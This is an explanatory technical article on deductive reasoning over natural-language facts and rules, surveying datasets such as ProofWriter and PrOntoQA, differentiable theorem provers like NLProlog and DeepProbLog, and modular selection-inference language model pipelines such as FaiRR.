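# Modular language model reasoners that build checkable proofs from given premises

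## Proving statements from given facts and rules

Deductive reasoning over natural language means working out whether a statement follows from facts and rules written in ordinary sentences, and showing how. A modular reasoner splits this work between several calls to language models. One module picks the premises for a step, and another draws a conclusion from those premises alone. The recorded steps form a proof that a person or program can check.

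In 1959, John McCarthy described the Advice Taker, a program that would reason from explicit knowledge. Such programs needed someone to write the knowledge in formal logic first, which was a serious obstacle. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) avoided this step by training a language model directly on facts and rules in English. The model correctly classified statements as true or false in 99% of new problems, but it gave no proofs, and much of the later research is on producing them.

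### A theory, a goal and a verdict

A problem consists of a theory, meaning the facts and rules that serve as premises, and a goal, meaning the statement to settle. (Many papers call the goal a hypothesis.) Here is a small theory about two people:

- F1: Anne is kind.
- F2: Anne is rough.
- F3: Bob is rough.
- R1: Kind people are young.
- R2: Rough people are young.
- R3: Young, rough people are quiet.
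- R4: Kind people are green.
- R5: Blue people are kind.

Suppose the goal is "Anne is quiet". Only R3 ends in "quiet", and it needs Anne to be both young and rough. F2 covers rough. No fact makes her young outright, but two rules can, so the goal has two proofs:

```
Proof A                          Proof B

Anne is quiet                    Anne is quiet
├─ R3                            ├─ R3
├─ F2 (Anne is rough)            ├─ F2 (Anne is rough)
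└─ Anne is young                 └─ Anne is young
   ├─ R1                            ├─ R2
   └─ F1 (Anne is kind)             └─ F2 (Anne is rough)
```

Each of these is a proof tree, with the goal at the root and premises at the leaves. Between them are intermediate conclusions, here "Anne is young", which the system has to write because they appear nowhere in the theory. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) defines the task this way. Proof B uses F2 twice, so a stricter drawing would have one F2 node with two arrows leaving it. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) accordingly defines a proof as a directed graph without loops.

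A distractor is a premise that a given proof does not need. R4 and R5 are distractors in both proofs. R2 is a distractor in proof A but is necessary for proof B, so whether a premise is a distractor depends on the proof.

"Anne is quiet" is *proved*, and "Anne is not quiet" is *disproved* because the theory proves the opposite. "Bob is kind" is *unknown* because neither it nor "Bob is not kind" has a proof. Only R5 could show that Bob is kind, and it applies only if he is blue, which no fact or rule establishes. All eight premises can hold in a world where Bob is only rough, young and quiet, and also in one where he is kind and green as well.

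That reading relies on the open-world assumption, under which a statement is not false just because it lacks a proof. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement the theory cannot prove is false, just as a railway timetable that lists no train at 3 a.m. means that no train runs then. "Bob is kind" is then false, and the third verdict is no longer possible.

The choice also changes what a proof looks like. A closed-world theory may contain a rule such as "if someone is young and not kind then they are big". This rule applies to Bob if he is young and the system cannot prove that he is kind. One leaf of the resulting proof tree is then a failed search instead of a premise. Checking a failed search requires the entire theory, while checking an ordinary step requires only the premises it cites. Adding a fact can also invalidate a conclusion. If the theory says that blue people are kind,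 the system can no longer prove that Bob is big once it is told that he is blue.

### Directions of search and ways of writing

A system can search for proof A starting from the facts or from the goal. Forward chaining starts from the facts and derives new statements until it reaches the goal. If it continues until the theory above yields nothing new, it derives that Anne is young, green and quiet and that Bob is young and quiet. Only two of those five statements are relevant to the goal. Backward chaining starts from the goal and breaks it into subgoals. Anne is quiet if she is young and rough. She is rough by F2, and she is young if she is kind, which is given by F1. When the goal is "Bob is kind", a backward search reaches a dead end after one rule, while a forward search must derive every statement it can before it can stop.

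Whichever direction it reasons in, a model can generate its proof all at once or one step at a time. In single-shot generation, it receives the goal and the theory and outputs the entire proof tree as one string, such as "F1 & R1 -> Anne is young; Anne is young & F2 & R3 -> goal". In stepwise generation, each call to the model adds one step, and the next call receives the proof so far. Tafjord and colleagues' system, ProofWriter, has both versions.

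### Connected, valid and faithful traces

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) gives four definitions for determining when the record left by a step-by-step system amounts to a proof.

1. A *reasoning step* is a pair ⟨s, i⟩. Here s stands for the selection, which may hold several statements, and i for the inference, which is always just one.
2. A *reasoning trace* is a pair ⟨C, T⟩, where C is the context (here, the theory) and T is a sequence of steps ⟨s₀, i₀⟩, ⟨s₁, i₁⟩, …, ⟨sₙ, iₙ⟩.
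3. A trace is *connected* if every statement in every selection sₖ either belongs to C or equals an earlier inference iⱼ, with j < k.
4. A trace is *valid* if it is connected and, in every step, i follows logically from s.

Proof A becomes a trace of two steps. The first has the selection {F1, R1} and the inference "Anne is young". The second has the selection {"Anne is young", F2, R3} and the inference "Anne is quiet". Without the first step, the trace is no longer connected, because "Anne is young" is neither in the theory nor inferred by an earlier step. A step that selects {F3, R4} and infers "Bob is green" leaves a trace connected, because both premises are in the theory, but makes it invalid, because R4 is about kind people and F3 only establishes that Bob is rough.

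Connectedness is much easier to guarantee than validity. If the selecting module can output only the labels of existing sentences, it cannot invent a premise. Validity depends on whether a language model draws the right conclusion, and Creswell and Shanahan concede that they cannot guarantee this for every step. A step can also have both properties and still be irrelevant to the goal. For example, "Anne is green" follows from F1 and R4 but does not help prove "Anne is quiet".

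A trace is faithful if the system computed its answer from it. Creswell and Shanahan call a system faithful when its underlying computations mirror the definition of logical validity. A model could reach the answer "proved" by a shortcut and then write out proof A without error. That trace would be valid but unfaithful. Reading it would not reveal the problem, because the fault lies in how the system produced the answer.

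### What the test sets contain

**RuleTaker** is the dataset Clark and colleagues built for their 2020 experiments, and the theory about Anne and Bob imitates its style. A program generates a random logical theory with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules, derives everything that follows, picks goals from the statements it could and could not derive, and turns it all into English with templates. Some theories assign attributes to people, and others relate animals to each other ("The cat chases the dog"). Proofs range from depth 0, where the goal is one of the facts, to depth 5. RuleTaker makes the closed-world assumption, so every goal is either true or false, and the two verdicts are equally common.

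ProofWriter is also the name of a data set. Tafjord and colleagues made it by regenerating RuleTaker to fix some inconsistencies about negation, and they added an open-world version in which the verdict can be "unknown". The data set has five parts, divided by maximum proof depth, with about 100,000 questions each. It lists every proof of every provable statement, which for some questions is more than 3,000 proofs.

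Such cases are rare, judging by an audit in *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026). The paper calls a step mandatory if it occurs in every proof of the goal. In the running example, the final step is mandatory, but the step to "Anne is young" is not, because either R1 or R2 can derive it. In ProofWriter's depth-5 questions, the smallest proof has 5.05 steps on average, and 4.74 of these are mandatory, so the questions do require about as much depth as advertised. The audit also found that 85–90% of the facts in the theories go unused, so much of the difficulty lies in ignoring them.

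**ParaRules** tests whether models can still reason correctly when facts and rules are worded more freely. Clark and colleagues had crowdworkers paraphrase template sentences, so "Bob is cold" might become "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold". The dataset has 40,000 questions on about 2,000 theories. Models trained only on template English answered at most 67% of the questions correctly, while a model also trained on paraphrases reached 98.8%.

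**PrOntoQA** comes from *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022). Its theories are small hierarchies of categories (cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals). Each proof applies one rule of inference, modus ponens, in one, three or five steps. For example, if all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, then one step proves that Fae is a carnivore. Each problem has exactly one proof. The sentences are simple enough for a program to translate a model's written reasoning back into logic and check it line by line. The standard version replaces real categories with invented ones such as "wumpus", so a model cannot answer from what it already knows about cats.

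**EntailmentBank** is the odd one out, because people wrote it. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, took 1,840 grade-school science questions and had trained annotators build a tree showing how each answer follows from simple facts, with 3.2 steps per tree on average. A typical step combines the fact that reflective objects reflect light with the fact that a mirror is a reflective object. Every goal is provable, so there is no verdict to give and the tree is the whole task. It comes in three grades of difficulty:

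- Task 1 supplies exactly the premises that the annotators' tree uses.
- Task 2 adds 15 to 20 distractors.
- Task 3 supplies a whole corpus of science facts, from which the system must retrieve its own premises.

"Entailment" here means what a person would typically infer, which is looser than logical entailment. Automatic scoring treats the annotators' tree as the only correct one, though it allows reordering. Dalvi and colleagues call this an approximation, and it is a fairly rough one.

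### Why a right verdict is weak evidence of reasoning

Guessing gets half of RuleTaker's verdicts right, and even a much higher score doesn't show that a model has learned the logic. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested the language model BERT on a simplified set of rule problems. They proved that BERT could in principle solve these problems by constructing weights that carry out forward chaining layer by layer. They then trained BERT in the ordinary way on problems from one random generator, and it scored 95% or better at every depth on fresh problems from that generator. On problems from a second generator, which covered the same space of theories and followed the same logic, accuracy at depth 6 fell to 57%, which shows that BERT had not learned the logic.

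The model had learned statistical cues. The number of rules alone, for example, helps predict whether a goal is provable. Without negation, an extra rule can make a goal provable but never unprovable, so theories with more rules tend to prove more goals. This cue is hard to avoid when generating data. Zhang and colleagues could remove it by balancing the data, but they argue that there are countless others and that removing them all at once is infeasible. Juran and colleagues report that ProofWriter's labels also follow a surface cue.

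A more direct test is to remove a premise the proof needs and check whether the model's answer changes. Clark and colleagues deleted, one at a time, sentences that every proof of a true goal depended on. Their model had answered 99% of the original questions correctly. When a deletion should have changed its answer to false, it switched in 81% of cases and kept answering "true" in the rest. The weakness persists, at least in small models. Juran and colleagues trained current ones on several mixtures of logic problems, and with every mixture the models still labeled goals as proved after an indispensable premise was removed.

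A model can write a proof before its answer without basing the answer on that proof. Creswell and Shanahan trained a model to write a full proof and then the answer, and tested it on ProofWriter problems that could not be proved because all the facts had been removed. It still answered 61% correctly, compared with 65% when the facts were included. When they replaced the premises in a multiple-choice version of EntailmentBank with those of an unrelated question, the model still answered 30% correctly, presumably because it already knew some of the science.

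Saparov and He compared verdicts with proofs across 48 experiments on models of the GPT-3 family. The share of correct verdicts tracked the share of sound proofs well when the standard of proof let a model skip obvious steps, so they consider the verdict a reasonable measure of reasoning ability. But they had built their dataset, PrOntoQA, to remove shortcuts, and the correlation may not hold where shortcuts exist. A correlation across experiments also doesn't guarantee that any single correct verdict comes with a sound proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that later models often write proofs containing errors that the same models reject when shown the faulty inference in isolation.

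Verdict accuracy on these datasets now barely distinguishes one system from another. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) asked five recent models for only the verdict on 200 PrOntoQA problems, and four got every one right. On ProofWriter, the best method they tried averaged 97%.

The verdict "unknown" deserves the least trust because it comes with no proof tree, and models often give it when they have merely failed to find a proof. When Juran and colleagues gave two current models provable and disprovable goals from another synthetic set, FLD×2, nearly every error was an answer of "unknown". A model that answers this way whenever it fails to find a proof will still be marked correct if the goal really is undetermined. Two imagined worlds, like those that left Bob's kindness open, are better evidence for "unknown". Juran and colleagues attach such worlds, called countermodels,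 to every undetermined problem they generate, while the older test sets require only the word "unknown".

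## Differentiable theorem provers

Differentiable theorem provers, an earlier design developed mainly between 2017 and 2020, use a conventional program for the logic and learning only to decide when two words mean roughly the same thing. Given the rule that kind people are young and the fact that Anne is gentle, a purely symbolic prover cannot conclude that Anne is young, because "kind" and "gentle" are different symbols. A differentiable prover can learn to match the two words and still return an explicit proof.

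### Exact and soft unification

These provers imitate Prolog, a logic programming language that searches by backward chaining. Prolog writes a statement as a predicate followed by its arguments, such as `kind(anne)`. "Kind people are young" becomes the rule

```
young(X) :- kind(X)
```

Here X is a variable, and the rule's head comes before ":-" and its body after. To apply the rule to the goal `young(anne)`, Prolog must unify the goal with the head, which means finding values for the variables that make the two identical. Setting X to `anne` does this, and the body becomes the subgoal `kind(anne)`. That subgoal does not unify with the fact `gentle(anne)`, so the search fails.

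Soft unification replaces the yes-or-no test with a score. Each predicate and constant has a vector, and two symbols match to the degree that their vectors lie close together. Variables work as they do in Prolog. Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, score a match between symbols a and b as

```
similarity(a, b) = exp(−distance between their vectors)
```

Identical symbols score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance between their vectors grows. Because the score changes smoothly with the vectors, gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, can adjust the vectors.

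### How the 2017 prover works

Two modules call each other. The OR module takes a goal and unifies it with every fact and rule head in the knowledge base, which serves as the theory. One success is enough. When OR uses a rule, it passes the rule's body to the AND module, which must prove every condition in it. AND takes the conditions in order, fills in the variables that already have values, and sends each condition back to OR.

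A depth limit stops the recursion. Rocktäschel and Riedel set it to 2, which under their definitions allows a proof to use one rule and then facts. In the running example, the proof that Anne is quiet chains two rules, so it would need a limit of 3. The prover also never applies the same rule twice in one proof.

The score of a proof is the minimum of its match scores, so a proof is as good as its weakest match. The score of a goal is the maximum over all its proofs. Suppose the theory holds the rule above and two facts, "Anne is gentle" and "Anne is rough". Training has placed "kind" at a distance of 0.2 from "gentle" and 2.0 from "rough", and "young" at 1.5 from "gentle" and 1.2 from "rough". The goal "Anne is young" then has four proofs:

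| Proof | Weakest match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, then "Anne is gentle" | kind / gentle | exp(−0.2) = 0.82 |
| Rule, then "Anne is rough" | kind / rough | exp(−2.0) = 0.14 |
| No rule, "Anne is gentle" | young / gentle | exp(−1.5) = 0.22 |
| No rule, "Anne is rough" | young / rough | exp(−1.2) = 0.30 |

The goal scores 0.82. Three of the four proofs are nonsense, but the prover has to score them anyway.

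The training examples come from the knowledge base. One fact is held out, and the prover tries to prove it from the rest, with a target score of 1. Replacing the fact's arguments with random constants gives statements that are presumably false, with a target of 0. If "Anne is young" is a true example, the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.2. This equals the distance between "kind" and "gentle", so reducing the loss pulls the two vectors together. If it is a false example, the loss is about 1.7 and the update pushes them apart. The other three proofs contribute nothing to the gradient, because only the highest-scoring proof determines the score.

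The prover learns rules in the same way. A user writes a template such as

```
p(X, Y) :- q(X, Z), r(Z, Y)
```

where p, q and r are vectors without names. Training moves these vectors along with the rest. Afterwards, anyone can read the rule by looking up the known predicate nearest to each vector. The lowest of these similarities serves as the rule's confidence, and no proof that uses the rule can score higher.

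Rocktäschel and Riedel tested the prover on predicting missing facts in knowledge bases. One of these, Countries, lists 244 countries with their neighbors and regions, and the task is to infer the region of countries whose location is missing. The baseline, ComplEx, scores each fact from vectors alone, without rules. On a ranking measure out of 100, the prover scored 56.7 against 48.4 for ComplEx in the hardest version of the task, but 90.8 against 99.4 in the easiest. The prover's results also varied greatly from run to run. A version of the prover that shared its vectors with ComplEx during training recovered the rule that location is transitive (if X is in Z and Z is in Y, then X is in Y) with a confidence of 0.90, but its confidence in the three-step rule needed for the hardest version of the task was only 0.32.

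The scores on the other three knowledge bases were too high. In *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language*, Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues (2019), including Rocktäschel and Riedel, report an error in the 2017 evaluation code. When they recalculated the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right answer always comes first, it fell from 0.60 to 0.35 on Kinship (family relations in an Aboriginal Australian community), from 0.75 to 0.61 on Nations and from 0.88 to 0.80 on the medical set UMLS. This casts doubt on the original main claim that the method beat ComplEx on three of four knowledge bases.

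### A million proofs for one rule

Prolog abandons a branch as soon as a match fails. In the soft version, a match fails outright only when two statements have different numbers of arguments or when a rule would repeat, so almost every branch survives. Rocktäschel and Riedel calculate how many proof scores the template above produces with a knowledge base of 1,000 facts. The first condition can match any fact, which gives 1,000 candidate values for Z. For each value, the prover must compare the second condition with all 1,000 facts. This produces 1,000,000 proof scores, of which the prover keeps only the highest. Their largest knowledge base had 10,686 facts, while Freebase, a general-purpose knowledge base, had over 637 million.

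The obvious fix is to follow only promising branches. Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale*, found that the highest-scoring proof paths alone give an accurate approximation of the full search. Their 2019 system, the Greedy Neural Theorem Prover, looks up the facts whose vectors are nearest to the current subgoal. For a single match against a fact, this loses nothing, because the prover keeps only the maximum score and the nearest fact has it. Choosing rules this way is riskier, because the rule whose head fits best may have a body that nothing supports, and the prover may already have dropped the rule that would have worked.

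Greedy selection made much larger knowledge bases practical. On WN18, drawn from the dictionary database WordNet, the greedy prover equaled ComplEx at 94.2 out of 100. The results on FB122, a set of 91,638 facts, are more informative because they separate test questions that logical rules can answer from those they can't. The prover did better than ComplEx on the questions rules can answer, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.977 against 0.887, but slightly worse on the rest, at 0.313 against 0.329.

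Following only the best proof also hinders training. *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration* (2019) describes a winner-takes-all effect in which the highest-scoring proof receives all the gradient, so a better rule that scores lower at first may never catch up. The paper proposes sending gradients to several proofs at once, either the top few or the best one of each structure. With this change, the prover learned complicated relationships better and needed very little data.

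Conditional theorem provers remove the fixed list of rules. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Minervini, Riedel and colleagues, 2020) trains a small network that takes the vector of a goal and produces a rule for that goal. Given a goal about grandparents, for example, the network should produce a rule whose body requires a parent of a parent. No hard cutoff separates chosen from rejected rules, so gradients can improve the choice. On Nations, the network proposed two rules per goal, while the 2017 prover tried sixty.

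Accuracy gains on standard knowledge bases were modest. The advantage was clearer on CLUTRR, which tests whether a system can infer how two members of a family are related. Minervini and colleagues trained on graphs with two to four family links and tested on graphs with up to ten. Most ordinary neural networks lost accuracy quickly as the graphs grew, though the LSTM, an older recurrent network, did surprisingly well. The conditional provers achieved the best results published at the time. They also reached nearly perfect training accuracy within 300 iterations, while the greedy prover never did. But the family links were supplied as a labeled graph, and extracting them from ordinary text remained an open problem.

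### NLProlog and matching whole sentences

*NLProlog* (Weber, Minervini and colleagues, 2019) applies soft unification to text without first translating it into logic. It finds two named entities in a sentence and treats the rest of the sentence as the predicate. "Socrates was born in Athens" becomes a statement about Socrates and Athens whose predicate is "ENT1 was born in ENT2". A pretrained sentence encoder turns this pattern into a vector, and a small trainable network adjusts the vector. The system can then match "is located in" with "lies in", although nobody has listed them as synonyms.

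A Prolog-style prover searches to depth 3 and ignores any match that scores below a threshold, initially 0.5. Whenever it completes a proof, it raises the threshold to that proof's score. Further matches can never increase a score, so a branch below the new threshold cannot lead to a better proof. The prover therefore prunes heavily and still finds the best proof, provided that proof scores at least 0.5.

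Weber and colleagues tested NLProlog on questions that require facts from several documents. On WikiHop questions about which country something belongs to, it answered 77.8% correctly, against 66.5% for the best neural baseline. On MedHop, which asks which drugs interact, it led 65.8% to 52.6% on the development set. But on MedHop's hidden test set it scored 29.3%, 18.5 points behind the baseline BiDAF. The researchers could not diagnose the drop because they had no access to the test questions.

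Weber and colleagues' ablations suggest that the rules contributed less to accuracy than the proofs imply. Without any rules, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on MedHop, 3.6 on countries and 4.6 on record labels, and did not change on the other two question types. Without the network that adjusts the entity vectors, MedHop accuracy fell from 65.8% to 37.1%. In one proof, the system placed a concert hall in Russia by making the hall's vector similar to that of Saint Petersburg. Of the 55 errors they examined, 49% came from matching the wrong entities. The system had learned, for instance, to guess a record label from the artist's country.

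### What a soft proof establishes

These provers score a goal by its best proof, so their traces are faithful in the sense that the answer is computed from the proof. However, the proofs can be invalid. For example, the greedy prover derived the true conclusion that Congo is part of Africa from a learned rule, "X is part of Y if X is an instance of Y", and the fact that Congo is an instance of an African country. This proof scored 0.787 but is invalid because it treats "Africa" and "African country" as interchangeable.

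*Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic* (Maene and De Raedt, 2023) analyzes a logical fault in the scoring itself. Suppose white matches grey at 0.5, grey matches black at 0.5, and white matches black at 0.25. If a proof's score is the minimum of its match scores, a proof that goes from white to black through grey scores 0.5, twice as much as the direct match. Maene and De Raedt also show that two logically equivalent theories can give the same goal different scores. Their system, DeepSoftLog, combines matches as probabilities. The proof through grey then scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as the direct match, and every proof can receive a gradient.

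### DeepProbLog and networks as sources of facts

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) joins networks and logic in a different way, keeping every symbol exact and using the network to supply uncertain facts. It extends ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which each fact can carry a probability, with neural predicates, whose probabilities come from a network. In its best-known example, a network takes an image of a handwritten digit and outputs a probability for each value from 0 to 9, and an ordinary program rule adds two digits. The training data label each pair of images only with their sum. The gradient passes back through the addition rule, so the network learns to read individual digits.

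The program combines proofs by the laws of probability. Suppose a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, either one sets off an alarm, and Mary then hears it and calls with probability 0.5. The probability that she calls is (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.14. The 2017 prover, which uses minimums and maximums, would give 0.2. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because proofs overlap (both here depend on Mary hearing the alarm), and the amount can grow very steeply with the size of the problem.

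Writing the known logic into the program helps DeepProbLog generalize. After training on single-digit sums, it could add three-digit numbers with only a small change to the program. On a sorting task where the network learned only whether to swap two numbers, DeepProbLog sorted lists of 64 items perfectly after training on lists of at most six. But someone has to write the program. DeepProbLog would not connect "gentle" with "kind" unless the programmer had supplied a rule or a neural predicate for that purpose, whereas soft unification can learn the connection.

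### The differentiable line in 2025 and 2026

Recent work continues to try to reduce the computation needed for proof search. In *DeepProofLog*, Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues (2025) train a network to choose every step of a backward proof. The network compares the vector of the whole current goal with the vector of each possible next goal and turns the comparisons into probabilities. The probability of a proof is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and an extra action lets the network abandon a hopeless branch early. When there are few enough possible goals, the system computes the result exactly by dynamic programming. Otherwise it learns from sampled proofs by reinforcement learning. Jiao and colleagues report better results than earlier systems of this kind, including on knowledge graphs. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025)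 instead guides the inference itself and shows how to apply the method to DeepProbLog programs.

*XLOG* (2026) presents a GPU engine that learns rules without the usual cubic growth in computing resources as the number of constants increases. *SoftReason* (2026) describes a forward-chaining system for answering questions about images. It does not convert images to discrete symbols before reasoning, so errors in the answer can be used to correct how it interprets the image. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) addresses networks that reach right answers while attaching the wrong meanings to their symbols. All this work starts from images, knowledge graphs or logic programs rather than theories written in plain sentences.

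### What language model pipelines kept

For theories written in plain sentences, researchers turned to pipelines of language models. They kept the explicit proof tree, the bound on depth and the practice of combining step scores into a proof score. Yang and colleagues' NLProofS also rates a proof by its weakest step. Researchers dropped the hand-made predicates and rule templates, and most also stopped training the whole system from its final answers. Rocktäschel and Riedel's system started with random vectors and had to learn from the knowledge base that two words were similar. A pretrained language model already represents "gentle" as similar to "kind", so LAMBADA, a later backward-chaining system, prompts a language model to judge whether a rule fits a goal.

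*NELLIE* (2022) falls between the two designs. It still searches backward and scores soft matches, but the score comes from a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model takes the known fact as the premise and the subgoal as the conclusion, so swapping them can change the score. Distance between vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't reflect the fact that "Rex is a poodle" proves "Rex is a dog" but not the reverse.

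## Selecting premises and drawing one inference at a time

Modular provers built from language models repeat a short loop:

1. *Select* the premises for one step, usually a rule and the facts that satisfy it.
2. *Infer* the statement that follows from them.
3. *Add* that statement to the theory, where later steps can use it like any given fact.
4. *Repeat* until the goal or its opposite appears, or until the system reaches a limit on rounds.

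The goal "Anne is quiet" takes two rounds:

```
Round 1
  select   R1  Kind people are young.
           F1  Anne is kind.
  infer    N1  Anne is young.

Round 2
  select   R3  Young, rough people are quiet.
           N1  Anne is young.
           F2  Anne is rough.
  infer    N2  Anne is quiet.
```

This record is proof A when read backward. Each useful round reduces the number of steps left to the goal, which was two at the start and is one once N1 is in the theory.

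A poor selection wastes a round, but the system can recover if it has enough rounds left. For example, if round 1 had derived the irrelevant "Anne is green", the goal would still be two steps away.

### ProofWriter: one long output or many short ones

Tafjord and colleagues' single-shot version of ProofWriter has no loop at all. They fine-tuned T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to read a goal and a theory with labeled sentences and then write the verdict followed by the whole proof. In their notation, proof A looks like this:

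```
# R3%N2 & F2 # R1%N1 F1 ; with N2: Anne is quiet. N1: Anne is young.
```

"%" links a rule to its conclusion, "&" joins two conditions, and "#" introduces a rule and whatever satisfies it. The intermediate conclusions come at the end because their labels don't refer to anything in the theory. The model gives its verdict before it starts the proof.

The iterative version runs the loop without a goal. The model receives the theory and a fixed request for a single-step inference, and it returns a new statement with the labels of the premises used to infer it. To train it, Tafjord and colleagues turned each theory into a series of examples. If a theory implies three further statements, the first example has one of them as its target. Each later example adds the previous target to the theory, so the fourth contains all three statements and has the target "None". The statements are added in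 random order, except that each comes after any others used in its proof. Each inference therefore needs exactly one rule application.

At test time the model runs repeatedly until it returns "None". The theory about Anne and Bob takes six calls, one for each of the five statements that follow from the theory and one for "None". A program searches the list for the goal and its negation only after the model has returned "None". If the program finds one of them, it joins the recorded steps into a proof. If it finds neither, the open-world verdict is "unknown".

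The two versions perform about equally well on proofs no deeper than those in their training data, but the iterative model does much better on deeper ones. Tafjord and colleagues trained both on problems up to depth 3 and tested them on problems up to depth 5, counting a proof as correct only if it exactly matched one of the proofs in the dataset. On closed-world problems of depth 5, the single-shot model got 27.4% of proofs right and the iterative model 87.8%. The single-shot model has to write a longer proof than any in its training data, whereas the iterative model makes only one inference per call. Errors add up over the rounds, but single steps are reliable enough to keep the total low.

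The single-shot model's verdicts remained much more accurate than its proofs. At depth 5, it gave the right verdict in 72.9% of cases. A smaller version of T5 gave the right verdict in 92.3%, but only 12.4% of its proofs were correct, so most of its verdicts can't have come from the proofs printed with them. Tafjord and colleagues also checked the larger model's proofs by asking it about each step separately. Only 13.8% of its depth-5 proofs were both correct and confirmed by this check.

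The iterative version also did better on unfamiliar wording. On hand-written theories about birds and electrical circuits, it got 97.0% of proofs right, against 84.5% for the single-shot version. Its weakness is that it chains forward without a goal, which wastes work. The theory also grows by a sentence each round, and in a few cases it reached T5's default limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

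### FaiRR: three modules, each with its own training

Iterative ProofWriter still selects and infers in a single call, and it writes the new statement *before* the labels of its premises. Nothing forces the statement to depend on the premises cited. Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, reversed the order and gave each part of the step to a separate model:

| Module | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
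| Rule selector | goal, all rules, all facts | one rule, or "stop" |
| Fact selector | goal, the chosen rule, all facts | one or more facts |
| Knowledge composer | the chosen rule and facts | a new statement |

The two selectors are classifiers and write no text. The rule selector's input has a marker in front of each rule and another at the beginning. The model scores every marker and selects the rule whose marker scores highest. If the marker at the beginning scores highest, the loop ends. The fact selector makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each fact, because a rule such as R3 needs two. The knowledge composer is a T5 model that writes the conclusion. A plain program then searches the results for the goal, as in ProofWriter.

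For "Anne is quiet", the modules could go through the same two rounds as above, and the rule selector should choose to stop in the third round.

Sanyal and colleagues trained the modules separately on existing ProofWriter data. Each ProofWriter example pairs a theory with a conclusion, a rule and some facts, and they split it into three training examples, one per module. When several rules could apply, they picked one at random as the target.

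Because both selectors receive the goal, FaiRR derives almost nothing irrelevant, and it runs about 3.5 times as fast as iterative ProofWriter. It pays for this on deep problems. The table gives the percentage of correct proofs on open-world problems after training up to depth 3, with T5 models of the same size:

| Proof depth | ProofWriter, single-shot | ProofWriter, iterative | FaiRR |
|---|---|---|---|
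| 1 | 99.3 | 97.5 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 97.6 | 96.4 | 96.1 |
| 3 | 91.2 | 95.5 | 85.5 |
| 4 | 46.9 | 93.4 | 77.4 |
| 5 | 24.4 | 82.3 | 68.1 |

Sanyal and colleagues examined 50 of FaiRR's errors. In 80% of them, the rule selector had ended the loop before the proof was complete. In the other 20%, the composer had drawn a wrong conclusion from its premises. An engineer can therefore tell which module to fix. The researchers also examined ProofWriter's errors, and about a fifth of these were harder to trace because the output made no sense or contained invented facts.

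FaiRR's verdict accuracy fell along with its proof accuracy, reaching 79.2% at depth 5. Single-shot ProofWriter still gave the right verdict 98.9% of the time at that depth, so checking its verdicts alone would not reveal that its proof accuracy had dropped sharply.

### Selection-Inference: the loop without training

FaiRR and ProofWriter both need thousands of worked proofs. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, showed that the loop can also run on an ordinary pretrained model with a few examples in its prompt. (Creswell and Shanahan's work on faithful reasoning is the sequel.) Their method, SI for short, uses the same language model in two roles. Writing Cₜ for the theory after t rounds, each round does the following:

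```
selection   sₜ   = Select(Cₜ, goal)
inference   iₜ   = Infer(sₜ)
theory      Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ plus iₜ
```

The selection prompt contains five solved examples, then the theory and the goal. Each example shows one selection in a fixed form, such as "Kind people are young. We know that Anne is kind. Therefore,". The inference prompt omits the goal. It shows selections in the same form with their conclusions filled in and ends with the new selection, which the model completes. A program keeps the first sentence of the completion as the new statement.

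SI can answer a question such as "What is Emily afraid of?" by using its last inference as the answer. ProofWriter cannot, because it needs a given statement to look for in its list of conclusions. However, SI has no way to determine when to stop, so Creswell and colleagues ran it for a fixed number of rounds and left the stopping problem to later work.

### Restricting selections to real premises

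Creswell and colleagues tried the obvious way to select premises, which is to let the model write them out, and found that it often made them up. The selecting model is given the goal, and an invented premise can be a quick way to reach it. If the model wrote "Kind people are quiet", the problem about Anne would end in one round. The inference module could not detect the mistake, because it receives only the selection and would correctly conclude from it that Anne is quiet.

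The same thing happens in chain of thought, where a model writes out its reasoning and its answer in one go. In one example, a model was asked what color Julius is, given that Julius is a frog, Greg is a white frog, and Brian is green. The model wrote that Brian is a frog, which is not in the text, and concluded that Julius is green.

SI avoids this by never letting the selecting model write a premise. With a prompted model, it scores every sentence in the theory by how likely the model would be to write it next:

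```
score(x) = sum of log p(token | prompt, theory, goal, selection so far)
           over the tokens of x
```

The highest-scoring sentence joins the selection and the prompt, and scoring starts again. In the example, R1 might score highest first. The text then reads "Kind people are young. We know that", and F1 should score highest as the continuation.

The number of facts to select varies because some rules have one condition and others have two. On the ProofWriter problems, Creswell and colleagues added ". Therefore," to the list of options. Selection stops when this option scores highest or when two facts have been selected. They found it difficult to teach the model when to stop by prompting alone.

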